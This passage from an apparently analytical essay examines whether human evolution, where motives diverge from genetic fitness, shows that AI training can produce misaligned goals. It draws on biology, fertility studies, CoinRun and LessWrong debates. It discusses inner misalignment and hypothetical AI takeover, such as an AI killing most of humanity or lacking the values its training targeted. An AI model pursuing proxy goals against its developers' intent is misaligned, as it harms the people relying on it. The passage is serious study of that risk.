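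Two philosophers of biology, Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens, also found the assumption critical. In their model, a rational actor who maximised inclusive fitness would choose what evolution favours if costs and benefits added up, but might not if they didn't. *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) studied populations divided into groups and found that individuals appear to maximise a weighted average of individual fitnesses, which differs from inclusive fitness.

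Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, replied that models like these had not used Hamilton's definition. They reanalysed the models using a version of that definition and assuming that variants differ in how likely they are to show each behaviour. They found that inclusive fitness was maximised.

That assumption resembles one Birch uses to explain why Hamilton's idea often works approximately. An animal that gives alarm calls reveals itself to predators and so benefits less from the calls of others, which means the effects of calling are not additive. Suppose the population's usual type calls with probability q and a mutant calls with probability q + δ, where δ is tiny. The direct effects of the mutation are proportional to δ. The non-additive effect is proportional to δ², because it requires both the mutant and its neighbour to differ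 slightly from the usual type. If δ is 0.01, δ² is 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore.

By 2020 the two sides were close to agreement. Lehmann and Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, found that inclusive fitness is in general a property of all the carriers of a gene taken together, and depends on events in earlier generations that no individual controls. Under weak selection these complications become negligible, and each individual appears, to a first approximation, to maximise its own inclusive fitness, provided that all the others do the same. This is a maximum in the game-theory sense that no individual can do better by changing alone. The whole population might still do better if everyone changed at once, as with the animals that sacrifice themselves one time in six.

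Birch separates two claims that defenders of inclusive fitness sometimes confuse. The first is that inclusive fitness is the right standard for judging whether a small change is an improvement. He imagines selection shaping a social strategy in three stages. It first increases what the animal gains for itself, then increases its help to relatives, and finally reduces how much that help lowers its own reproduction. The favoured mutations raise the animal's inclusive fitness at every stage, but those in the second stage lower its own reproductive success. The second claim is that organisms actually reach a maximum. Birch regards this as an empirical conjecture, true of some populations some of the time, because a changing environment, chance or genetic constraints can stop improvement early.

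The evolution analogy needs only the first claim, because we can ask what values an AI has learned even if its training doesn't reach the best possible score. But the second claim affects how strong the evidence from humans is. If human ancestors were close to maximising inclusive fitness and modern humans are not, the human case resembles CoinRun, where good behaviour in training concealed a proxy. If the ancestors were never close, some of the mismatch may exist simply because selection was incomplete. Humans would then be more like an undertrained network, which tells us little about what would happen with more training.

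### Sotala's objection

In 2023 Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology on LessWrong, disputed the premise more directly. He argued that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait in a particular environment, not a goal of selection. For example, selection favours dark moths in one place and light moths in another.

Sotala gives the example of bacteria that produce a toxin and an antidote to it. Producing both takes energy, but it gives the bacteria an advantage while there are vulnerable rivals to poison. Once those rivals are gone, selection can favour bacteria that produce neither. Sotala thinks reversals like this are common, because any trait that uses energy can become wasteful when conditions change.

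The idea that fitness is a measurement has support outside the AI debate. A 2013 paper on *concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that under each one fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. According to the paper, this is why the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness.

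Sotala accepted the weak conclusion that an AI trained to do X in one context may not do X in another. He objected to a stronger version, in which humans were optimised for fitness and have completely diverged from it, giving us strong reason to expect AI behaviour to become almost unrecognisable. That version requires evolution to have optimised consistently for one thing. If it didn't, humans may lack a single goal only because evolution had no single target.

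One commenter agreed with most of Sotala's biology but thought the analogy still held. Supervised learning usually has a fixed objective, but reinforcement learning often doesn't, especially with several agents. AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind trained partly through games against itself, might learn a tactic early in training that beats weak opponents. Once its opponents learn to counter that tactic, training no longer rewards it. In the commenter's view, the argument for inner misalignment never depended on a fixed objective.

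Sotala replied that AlphaGo is rewarded for winning throughout its training. The bacteria seemed to him more like a Go program that developers reward for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, and so on.

I don't think that comparison is right. Bacteria leave more copies by growing faster than their rivals both before and after the reversal. Making the toxin is a tactic that stops working, like the tactic in Go. Another commenter made the same point about fur. When animals move from a cold place to a warm one, selection switches from long fur to short, but it favoured "long fur if cold, otherwise short fur" all along, and some animals grow different coats in different conditions. One could in principle write fitness as an enormous list of such conditional rules.

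That commenter also posed a harder problem for Sotala by asking what evolution would have had to do differently to select for fitness itself, if it selected only for particular traits. There doesn't seem to be an answer, because selecting for fitness already means favouring whatever coincides with it in the cases that arise, just as rewarding the coin in CoinRun favoured whatever coincided with reaching it. The same is true of training an AI to act on human values, so calling the criterion a measurement doesn't solve the problem.

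But Sotala is right that a constant scoring rule does not put constant pressure on any particular motive, and these replies don't address that point. AlphaGo's training pushed it towards winning from the first game, and it could represent winning. No human ancestor could represent inclusive fitness, so selection had to work through more specific motives, whose usefulness kept changing. Sotala concludes optimistically that developers could train an AI towards one explicit goal from the beginning and should expect better alignment than evolution achieved. That is plausible for a goal as clear as winning at Go, but less so for language models, whose developers change the training objective between stages and often reward whatever a second network predicts people will like.

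The first commenter eventually rested the argument on abstract drives alone, such as curiosity or the fear of death. These drives leave the choice of actions to reasoning, so they can produce very different actions when circumstances change. Sotala thought this was a different argument from the ones he had criticised, and he was right, because Soares and Yudkowsky had both explicitly compared humans with a fitness objective. The argument from abstract drives doesn't need that comparison, but anyone who drops the comparison can't use human history to show that training on an objective fails to produce a desire for it.

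### Traits and molecules

Some versions of the argument also get the supposed objective wrong. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, another LessWrong post, criticises writers, including Yudkowsky and Soares in their 2025 book, for treating the "goal" of a gene as making as many copies of a molecule as possible. This uses "gene" in the molecular sense, a stretch of DNA. Selection acts on genes in the Mendelian sense, which are units of heredity that make offspring resemble their parents in some respect.

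If natural selection optimised the number of DNA molecules, cells should be full of spare DNA. DNA takes up a tiny share of the resources most animals use, so an animal could make several extra copies of its genome in every cell with little extra effort. Animals generally don't do this, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei, along with the DNA inside. Extra DNA that never reaches a descendant does nothing to spread a heritable trait. The post acknowledges intermediate cases, such as viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome.

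This weakens any version of the analogy that infers a mismatch from people's indifference to DNA. Hardly anyone would pay to fill a warehouse with vats of their own DNA, but selection wouldn't favour doing so either. The post quotes a passage accepting that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but questioning whether they care about "genes, specifically". The post replies that passing on traits through offspring who inherit them is what propagating one's genes amounts to.

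The example of contraception still holds despite the objection, because a person who has no children, and does nothing to help relatives have more, passes on fewer heritable traits as well as less DNA. The objection also doesn't show that people want what selection favours. The post argues that humans are "somewhat" aligned with propagating their genes, because most of them want a future with many people who resemble them. But selection within the human population acts on variants that differ between people, and can't increase the frequency of a gene that everyone already has. A future full of other people's descendants would satisfy that wish even if one's own variants disappeared. The desire of parents to have children of their own is much better evidence for the post's claim.

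### The premises without a goal

All three of the premises about human history, and the fourth, which compares selection with gradient descent, can do without a goal of evolution:

1. For a very long time, heritable variants that raised the inclusive fitness of human ancestors tended to become more common than their rivals.
2. This left humans with many motives that used to go along with such success, and generally without a motive to make their own variants more common.
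3. People kept those motives in new environments, and after they found out how selection works.
4. Gradient descent also keeps what does well by some criterion in the cases it meets, and it does not thereby make the criterion into the system's goal.

In this form, the first premise withstands the objections in this section because it doesn't require a maximum, a rising total or an intention. Birch's standard for small improvements is enough to support it. Together with the second premise, it still supports the conclusion that training on X need not produce a desire for X.

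The restatement weakens the argument somewhat. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky presents human evolution as optimisation on "a very exact, very simple loss function". The counting is simple, since one only has to track whose variants became more common. But what raised an ancestor's fitness depended on the climate, the neighbours and the other genes around, and changed as they did. Human evolution therefore can't show what happens when a process steadily optimises for one simple goal that the learner can represent.

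It is also harder to say how far human values depart from genetic fitness. Soares warns of an AI that includes goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, and this comparison requires some measure of how much fitness figures in human values. The answer depends on whether one looks at what people say they want, how they treat their relatives or how many children they have.

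## How far human motives track fitness

There are at least three ways to measure how much fitness figures in human values. The first is whether people want fitness as such and would give up other things to get it. The second is how much they do that spreads their genes, whatever their reasons. The third is how much fitter they would have been if they had made the best available choice.

In CoinRun, an agent could get good results even though its aim didn't match the intended one. While the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level, the agent did about as well as a coin-seeker would have. It did far worse once the coin was moved, although its aim was no more mismatched than before.

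### Carrying out adaptations and maximising fitness

Tooby and Cosmides, along with the anthropologist Donald Symons, explained how animals can carry out adaptations without aiming at fitness. In their account, the brain has many specialised mechanisms, each responding to something that correlated with fitness in ancestral environments, such as food, mates, offspring or kin. A gazelle runs from a lion because it is afraid, and its brain doesn't need to represent its future descendants.

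An animal would have trouble calculating its fitness. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) point out in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* that the effects of a choice on fitness may not appear for many generations, so every organism has to rely on imperfect proxies.

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour suits an animal's surroundings, nevertheless build models in which animals act as if they were maximising fitness. In one of the first, the ornithologist David Lack proposed that the number of eggs birds lay matches the largest number of chicks they can feed, on average. He tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If he was right, parents with their original number of chicks should raise more survivors than parents with chicks added or removed.

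Later experiments of this kind gave mixed results. In some species, including kestrels, birds given extra chicks raised more young than birds left alone. But the extra work shortened the kestrel parents' lives and left them with fewer later broods, so their total fitness fell. The corrected model can predict a kestrel's brood size without assuming that kestrels know about this tradeoff.

The two approaches are compatible, since one describes the mechanism and the other predicts the result. They conflict when conditions change quickly, because an animal that calculated its fitness would adjust, while one carrying out old adaptations would keep behaving as before and do worse. Most behavioural ecologists agree with Tooby and Cosmides on this point about modern humans. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* describes a general assumption in the field that people in industrial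 societies are unlikely to maximise fitness, and suggests that this is partly why researchers neglected these populations.

### Soares's thought experiments

Soares tests whether people explicitly desire fitness by imagining offers that a fitness maximiser would accept. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that is better at what this enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If your lack of interest in art would put off potential partners, the person will also make you just attractive enough to compensate. Anyone who valued beauty only as a means to having descendants should accept. Soares would refuse, and he doubts that people who share his reluctance are thinking about how many offspring they would have when they look for their reasons.

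Soares then makes a harsher offer, in which you die now and an entity made from your atoms spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. For a pure fitness maximiser this is close to the best offer imaginable, but Soares expects people to find it abhorrent. Refusing it doesn't prove much by itself, because most people don't want to die. Soares adds that he would happily be replaced by something that used his atoms to pursue what he would value on full reflection, which suggests that he objects to the goal and not just to dying. But he expects that this second entity would soon bring him back, which weakens the comparison.

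He also asks whether parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. He thinks the parents would still love them. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* distinguishes heritable traits from the molecules that carry them, which makes this case less convincing than the others. Silicon children who resembled their parents, and had descendants who resembled them, would arguably still pass on the family's traits.

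A better test would keep the child's DNA but remove the genetic relationship to the parents. Suppose a couple learns that the hospital swapped two babies and that they have raised someone else's child. They would probably still love that child, but also desperately want to find their own. Their love for the child they raised would be hard to explain if people cared only about fitness. Still, their wish to find their biological child suggests that relatedness matters to them.

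*Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999) proposes that men care for children partly because it benefits the child's fitness and partly because it affects their relationship with the child's mother. A man can therefore have reasons to look after a stepchild who carries none of his genes.

Soares's offers are good evidence that fitness is not the one thing people ultimately want. They don't show that people give fitness no weight, because someone who valued beauty, survival and descendants could also turn down the first two offers. They also don't measure how much people's ordinary behaviour raises their fitness.

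Soares considers the objection that selection would already have made any small change to human psychology that dramatically raised a person's fitness. This is a reasonable guess about ancestral environments but a bad one about rich countries today, where wanting five children instead of two would probably raise a person's fitness a lot.

### Small families and later descendants

Small families might still serve fitness in the long run. Parents with few children can spend more on each, and if this made the children successful enough to have larger families, the parents could have more grandchildren.

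The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his co-workers tested whether the fertility of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, maximised their fitness, and reported in 1995 that it did not. Children from smaller families did better in education or income, but they didn't go on to have more children of their own. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) describes the survey, which consisted of 7,107 short interviews and 1,325 longer ones between 1990 and 1993.

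That study looked only one generation ahead, and Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) thought its sample might also be biased. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, they used Swedish records on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and traced their descendants up to 2009.

To estimate a person's long-term fitness, the researchers multiplied the number of further children each descendant could expect by that descendant's relatedness to the person, and added up the results. A grandchild who could expect 1.2 more children, for example, would add 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 to the total.

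Goodman and colleagues found that estimated fitness rose in an almost straight line with the number of children, with a correlation of 0.84. If moderately small families were best, fitness would have peaked at some number of children and then fallen. Because a childless person has no descendants, the line starts at zero, so four children brought roughly twice the fitness of two. People in the study had 1.7 children on average.

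People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more, and were much more likely to go to university. The grandchildren of people from the small families had the same advantages, though weaker. But people from the large families had slightly higher estimated fitness.

The estimate could miss some of the cost of a large family, because people who have many children may be healthier or have more help than people who have few. It also counts only direct descendants. A childless woman whose help allowed her sister to have two extra children would score zero, although by Hamilton's rule she gained as much inclusive fitness as she would have from one child of her own. Still, people would have to help their relatives a great deal to close the gap between 1.7 children and the best family size, which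 is far higher according to the data.

The studies measure behaviour, so they can't show directly what people wanted. Someone who wanted eight children but could afford only one looks the same in these records as someone who wanted only one. The Swedish data allow a rough check on whether money was the limit. People born into high-status families had somewhat more children than others, mainly because fewer of the men were childless. But their children had no more children than average, and by 2009 their grandchildren had fewer, largely because they started later. If these families were trying to have as many descendants as possible and only money was stopping them, the richer ones should have continued to have more children than others in each generation.

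### Contraception, choice and circumstance

Contraception, the standard example in the evolution analogy, shows that people can want sex without wanting children, but it doesn't fully explain why families became small. Kaplan and colleagues date the start of the fertility decline to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America, and to the start of the nineteenth century in France. The contraceptive pill arrived decades later. Fertility in the United States rose again until the late 1950s, then fell below the level needed to replace the population by the mid-1970s. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists the separation of sex from reproduction as one of several competing evolutionary explanations.

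Kaplan's group prefers an explanation based on wealth. Almost all of a forager's wealth is food, stored in people's bodies. A well-fed woman conceives more easily, so a psychology that led people to acquire food, learn skills and invest in their children's skills also tended to give them more descendants. Money and land broke this connection because having more of them doesn't make a woman more fertile. Modern economies pay very well for education, so parents keep investing in their own and their children's skills, but the resulting wealth no longer leads to more children.

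On this account, the main proxy is success in acquiring and investing resources, and the distribution shift is the arrival of a wage economy. This fits the Swedish results better than an explanation based on sex alone. Kaplan and colleagues did not consider their American data a definitive test, partly because they had run some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses.

Some people have fewer children than they want. Educated people in particular often wait until they have finished their training and found a suitable partner, and some then discover that they can no longer have as many children as they wanted. Because effective birth control prevents most families from exceeding their target, these shortfalls pull the average below what people want, even if their wishes haven't changed. In its 2025 report, the United Nations Population Fund also describes the real crisis as people's difficulty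 in deciding freely whether, when and how many children to have, according to Eastern Mirror (2025).

Low fertility is evidence about people's values only insofar as it reflects how many children they want. If a couple want two children but have one because of infertility, the evidence is that they wanted only two. A couple who wanted to maximise their fitness, and could afford to feed and house more children, would aim much higher.

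International fertility figures do not separate people who choose to have fewer children from people who have fewer for other reasons. They usually give the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The rate was almost 5 in 1950, according to IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026).

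A paper from August 2026 by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick concludes that global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate, which they put at about 2.2 children per woman once child deaths in poorer countries are included. The United Nations' central projection places this drop about two decades from now, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). Either way, such low averages are a reason to doubt that most people are trying to maximise their descendants, but they don't distinguish people who don't want more children from people who can't have them.

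### Whether a stronger drive would have backfired

Perhaps humans didn't evolve a stronger desire for children because it would have left them with fewer descendants. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this case in a reply to a commenter. Evolution could easily have made humans more obsessed with babies or given them a stronger sex drive. The fact that it didn't suggests that such people would have lost out in other ways, perhaps by spending less effort on their communities or on understanding their surroundings. The commenter wondered how anyone could measure this, but said that actual baby production is easy to measure and that humans are doing "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum".

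One testable version of the idea is that extra births cause so many deaths among the other children that the parents end up with fewer survivors. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson, 2012) covers 163,827 births to 101,195 mothers in 27 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. With each additional birth to a mother, the odds that a given child of hers would reach age five fell by 14%. Overall, 5.9 children survived for every one who died.

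Whether a 14% drop is large enough to make more births a bad strategy takes some arithmetic. Suppose those average odds apply to a mother of five, and that each further birth multiplies them by 0.86:

| Births | Odds of survival for each child | Chance of survival for each child | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 86% | 4.3 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 84% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 74% | 7.4 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 57% | 8.5 |
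| 20 | 0.6 | 38% | 7.6 |

The sixth birth adds about 0.84 of an expected survivor and reduces the expected number of survivors among the other five children by about 0.1, so it substantially increases fitness. In this example, the number of survivors peaks at about 15 births. The researchers' own estimates, which allowed for differences between countries and mothers, were similar. In Mali, the number of births that maximized survivors was about 14 for tall, educated, wealthy women in cities and about 19 for women with few advantages. These peaks are extrapolations, because fewer than 5% of the mothers had more than ten births. But actual fertility was far below the predicted optimum everywhere, and national averages rarely exceed eight births per woman even in traditional populations.

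Other studies mostly agree. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found only one in which mothers with the most births had fewer surviving children. The best-known exception to the general pattern is the Dogon of Mali. An earlier study concluded that 83% of Dogon women had the number of births that maximised how many of their children survived to age ten.

The disadvantages of a large family may come later, when surviving children compete for land or livestock. A land reform in rural Ethiopia provided a natural experiment. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where sons inherited land from their parents, but brothers made little difference where the government had redistributed the land. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* also reports that Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries faced a trade-off between the number of children they had and how successful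 those children were. But before modern times, parents who faced this problem usually favoured some heirs over others rather than having fewer children.

The remaining limit on births is the mother's body. Pregnancy takes a lot of energy, and women who are underfed, overworked or breastfeeding are less likely to conceive. Every birth also puts the mother's life at risk, and her existing children depend on her. A stronger wish for children couldn't have removed these limits, and a woman who overrode them might have died sooner. This makes the reply plausible for human ancestors. If sexual desire and affection for babies already led to about as many births as their bodies could sustain, an additional desire for descendants would have made little difference.

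Women have far fewer births than the model predicts, and Lawson and colleagues infer from this that reproduction has large unmeasured downsides. But this inference assumes that the women are close to the true optimum, so it can't also be evidence that they are. It therefore remains uncertain whether ancestral humans were more like the CoinRun agent in training or an undertrained network.

This reply fails for modern Sweden, where food is plentiful, childbirth is much safer, and having more children still meant having more descendants. So past trade-offs may explain why selection never gave people a stronger desire for children, but they don't show that the desire serves fitness well today.

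### Children, kin and lineage

Humans are strongly motivated to do many things that raise their fitness. Most people want children, parents make enormous sacrifices for them, and relatives often help. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* reports that people whose maternal grandmother was alive when they were 15 went on to have more children. Inclusive fitness theory predicts this kind of pattern, but the finding is only an association, and the same data suggest that siblings may have competed with each other.

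Some people deliberately try to continue their lineage. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe a strategy of "heirs and spares", in which parents have several sons because they can't know which will survive or be fit to inherit, and then leave most of the property to one. This comes closer to an explicit desire for descendants than anything in Soares's examples. But a family that keeps its estate intact may care more about the estate and the family name than about its genes, and we can't tell from the inheritance rules alone which it cares about more.

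These facts bear on Soares's warning about an AI whose objectives include goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. Such an AI might be devoted to something close to human welfare and still make choices that people would regret. Parental love has a comparable mismatch with fitness. It is among the strongest human motives, but it is directed at particular children and how their lives go. Parents who would die for the child they have may decide not to have another, and see no conflict between the two. How bad the AI's choices would be depends on what it was devoted to and what options it had, and we can't learn either from human parents.

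### Selection on present-day fertility

Selection continues in modern populations, because people still differ in how many children they have. Goodman and colleagues note that studies estimating its direction from family sizes consistently find selection for earlier first births in both sexes. One study of American women also found selection for shorter height and lower cholesterol and blood pressure. The Swedish results support using family sizes this way, because the number of children was a good guide to long-term fitness.

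But traits that go with large families won't spread genetically unless they are heritable. This is hard to establish, as education shows. Educated people tend to have fewer children, which might mean that selection is acting against inherited traits that keep people in school. But Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder cite year-by-year data in which, for at least some populations, having children cut short women's education more than education kept them from having children. Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, which they thought necessary to show whether these fertility differences are changing the population's genes.

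A stronger wish for children is an obvious trait for selection to favour. When sex usually led to pregnancy, people who didn't much want children often had them anyway. With reliable contraception, how many children people have depends more on how many they want. Suppose a genetic variant strengthens the wish for children and gives its carriers 5% more children than other people, and, for simplicity, that each child takes after one parent. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation, so the variant takes about 94 generations to go from 1% of the population to 50%, or roughly 2,600 years at 28 years per generation. With a 20% advantage, it would take about 700 years.

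The Swedish families show little sign of anything this strong. After adjustment for social position and other differences, people from families of seven or more had only about 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Higher death rates in the large families hid part of their advantage. These generations also lived through a rapid change in family size, which could have masked inherited differences. Still, this evidence suggests that parents with many children passed on little tendency to have large families.

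The third premise, that people kept their old motives in new environments, therefore describes only the first few generations after a very large change. We can't yet tell from human history whether those motives would survive a hundred more generations of selection with contraception available.

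## Whether population size and counts of organisms matter

About 8 billion people are alive, although few of them try to maximise their fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argued that the size of this population makes human evolution an example of successful alignment. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1, which he calls a mild success, and humans a score of more than 10,000. He thinks that when Soares complains about condoms, he is criticising one detail of the design and ignoring how well it performed.

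In 2024 another LessWrong writer, tailcalled, asked why arguments about evolution single out humans when a species of marine bacterium has far more members than any ape species.

### What the human total measures

Cannell's ratio is about right. His estimate of 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees means humans outnumber them by between 27,000 and 80,000 to one, or 4.4 to 4.9 orders of magnitude. The rarest great ape, the Tapanuli orangutan, has fewer than 1,000 members, and humans outnumber it by about ten million to one.

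Most of this lead is recent. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), wild animals made up essentially all of the roughly 120 million tonnes of land mammals alive 100,000 years ago. Humans with brains much like ours already existed, but there were too few to affect the total. Even in the 1850s, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed roughly 200 million tonnes, about as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. People and their animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, and the Weizmann Institute puts wild mammals at 60 million. Humans have also cleared much of the forest that other great apes live in, so part of the ratio reflects the apes' decline.

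Cannell thinks the timing helps his case. Human motives evolved among hunter-gatherers, and when that way of life began to disappear about 10,000 years ago, human numbers exploded instead of collapsing. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects mismatched motives to ruin a species as soon as its environment changes. But growth on this scale doesn't require people to want many descendants. Suppose 5 million people were alive 10,000 years ago, a common round figure. Reaching 8 billion is a 1,600-fold increase over about 357 generations of 28 years, and

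1,600^(1/357) ≈ 1.021,

so the population grew by about 2% per generation. On average, each couple had about 2.04 children who went on to have children themselves.

For most of human history, food and disease limited the population far more than people's wishes did. Our World in Data attributes the recent growth in mammal biomass to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, better crops and cleared land. The size of the human population is therefore mostly evidence of human ability, which nobody in this debate doubts.

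A species' abundance can reveal little about its motives. Cattle make up 38% of the world's mammal biomass, and humans 36%. Cattle are this abundant because people like beef and milk, and the animals' own desires have very little to do with it.

### Relative frequency

The commenter TekhneMakre objected that Cannell was measuring the wrong quantity, because selection acts on relative frequency, not totals. Humans pass up obvious chances to make their own variants more common, often knowingly. Cannell called this a nitpick, saying that humans do well by any reasonable measure.

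Humans as a whole can't do well by relative frequency, though, because the variants' shares at any position in the genome always add up to 100%. If one variant rises from 10% to 11%, the others together fall from 90% to 89%, whether the species has 8 billion members or 8,000. TekhneMakre was therefore right that the choice of measure matters. But relative frequency also can't show that humanity as a whole has failed, only that particular people spread their variants less than they could have.

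Cannell also argued that selection acts on groups and species. A gene that ruins its population can disappear with it, so selection at larger scales favours defences against such genes. TekhneMakre accepted that this happens but thought that nearly all selection takes place within a gene pool. He also complained that anyone can take an extreme result of a search and claim it was the goal all along.

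The late rise in human numbers supports TekhneMakre's view. Competition between species may have favoured humans once they were numerous, but their numbers rose sharply after the human brain had evolved. Selection therefore can't have been favouring a population of billions while it shaped human motives.

### What counts as success

Cannell thinks it is irrelevant whether each person is aligned with evolution, because evolution runs many flawed trials at once, and most individuals can fail without the species failing. He defines the failure of a species as extinction or something close to it. He compares evolution to the whole technology industry, and brains to the AI systems the industry produces.

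Steven Byrnes asked separately whether a system trained on X will explicitly want X and how likely it is to "catastrophically fail to achieve X at all" if nobody makes a particular effort to align it. He agreed that present-day humans clear the very low bar of avoiding catastrophic failure. He guessed that the kind of AI he expects people to build has about a 50% chance of failing catastrophically, but he didn't base this guess on evolution, which he thinks is too unlike AI training to help.

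The number of humans is relevant to Byrnes's question. The existence of 8 billion people is a good counterexample to the claim that a mismatch between motives and fitness always leads quickly to extinction. It is a much weaker reply to the prediction that an AI will leave humanity with far less than it could have had. One commenter guessed that the future would contain about 1% of what evolution would "want" if it could want anything, and expected a similar fraction for human values under AI. Cannell replied that 1% of the maximum is not a failure in most endeavours, since even the richest people own a tiny fraction of all the wealth anyone could own. He added that the usual warning is that AI will kill everyone, not that it will keep people below 1% of the best possible future.

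That accurately describes the warning, but his standard is very lenient. He said that a future with only millions of humans would still be a partial success. An AI takeover that killed 99.9% of humanity would meet this standard, because 8 million people would still be alive.

Cannell's point about flawed individuals also depends on there being many of them. A reader of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a follow-up dialogue between Cannell and one of his critics, asked him to imagine a single superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising their number of descendants. The reader asked whether Cannell would call that a success.

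A species can survive even if many of its members want no children, because others have several. A single AI has no others to compensate for it, so the result could be disastrous if it lacked the values its training was meant to instill, as some people lack the desire for children. A world with many competing AIs would be closer to Cannell's comparison, unless they were all copies of one model.

### Present success and the future

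Several commenters thought Cannell was declaring success too early, because people may eventually edit their genes beyond recognition, or upload their minds to computers and have no DNA at all. One compared his position to building a superintelligence and saying that it hasn't killed us yet. Cannell answered that predictions are not evidence. It is circular to argue that AI will destroy humanity, that evolution therefore failed at alignment, and that AI will therefore probably destroy humanity.

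However, the argument isn't circular if it starts from what people want now. A commenter pointed out that finding a plot to kill us inside an AI would be strong evidence of misalignment while we were still alive. Cannell agreed, because the plot would be an observation and not a prediction. By the same reasoning, some people's present wish to leave biology behind is evidence about what they would do if they could, and so are the answers to Soares's offers in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. CoinRun showed that past success can't replace this evidence.

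The strength of this evidence depends on whose wishes we consider. Cannell's critic mostly knew people who would like to move beyond biological life, but admitted that these people might not be typical. Cannell doubted that most transhumanists (people who want to use technology to transform human nature) would want to end biological life, and gave the opinions little weight.

Cannell himself hopes that humans will eventually separate from their genes to some extent, because otherwise the future is "just be fruitful and multiply, forever". TekhneMakre answered that this hope is exactly what misalignment with evolution looks like. Cannell replied that evolution would continue through the replication of ideas and other kinds of information.

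Byrnes explained why looking at the past could not settle what evolution rewards. The history of life is what we would expect if it rewarded copies of literal DNA, copies in DNA or accurate simulations, or copies in anything that does DNA's job. If everyone uploaded their minds, the result could be a great success by one of these measures and a total failure by another. Cannell reasonably considers the information more important than the molecule, but the size of today's population isn't evidence for either view.

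Another commenter argued that selection may eventually correct low fertility by favouring people who want children, but nothing similar automatically pulls AI towards human ethics. Cannell suggested that cultural evolution might, because the people building AI have values shaped by thousands of years of competition between ideas. But that competition favours ideas that spread, which are not always good for people.

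### The missing traces of other intelligent species

Cannell argues that intelligence does not commonly make species stop reproducing. If it did, he would expect the historical record to include intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out or the ruins of cities built by relatives of elephants, but no such traces are known.

Our own survival is hard to learn from because observers can only find themselves where observers exist. Suppose 100 planets each produce one intelligent species, and 90 of these species eventually stop reproducing and die out. Anyone on these planets who asks whether their species has survived so far will find that it has. Our survival can rule out failures that happen very quickly, and long population growth is better evidence than survival alone. But neither can distinguish a species that will last from one whose problems have not started.

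The absence of ruins doesn't have this problem, because we could still be here if we had found some. But if an earlier intelligent species had succeeded, we might expect to see it flourishing today, and we don't. The simplest explanation is that no earlier species reached this stage, in which case the record is no evidence of how often such species fail.

To test this, let a be the chance that one earlier species became as intelligent as humans, q the chance that such a species dies out through mismatched motives, and d the chance that we would have found its remains. If a surviving species would now share the planet with us, and we would certainly notice it, the probability of finding neither survivors nor ruins is

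(1 − a) + aq(1 − d).

This rises with q, so the silence is evidence that failure is *common*. Perhaps, though, a surviving species would have taken over the planet and prevented humans from evolving. Then we must divide by the probability that humans evolve at all, (1 − a) + aq, and the silence favours rare failure. With d at 50%, the chances of finding nothing are as follows:

| Assumption | If 10% of such species fail | If 90% fail |
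|---|---|---|
| a is 50%, and survivors would share the planet with us | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| a is 50%, and survivors would have prevented humans | 95.5% | 76.3% |
| a is 1%, and survivors would have prevented humans | 99.95% | 99.55% |

Cannell's inference works in the second row, but the evidence is weak, raising the odds of the lower failure rate over the higher one by a factor of only 1.25. This row also takes the existence of humans as given. Someone who counts our existence as further evidence gets the first row's figures, because humans are more likely to evolve where earlier intelligent species have died out. If intelligence rarely evolves, as in the third row, the missing traces are almost no evidence about the failure rate.

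A commenter on Cannell's post listed three similar explanations: misalignment is rare, intelligence is rare, or intelligent species usually leave biology behind, so that only one such transition happens and we are in it. The commenter thought the truth was a combination of the last two.

We couldn't conclude much from even a clear fossil of an intelligent species. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out, but their bones don't show that they lost interest in having children. Researchers usually attribute their extinction to climate, small populations and modern humans. Cannell also suggested that successful civilisations would run many simulations of their own history, which would make it more likely that we are in the past of a successful one. This depends on what such civilisations would want to simulate, and we have no evidence about that.

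### The leading organism depends on the measure

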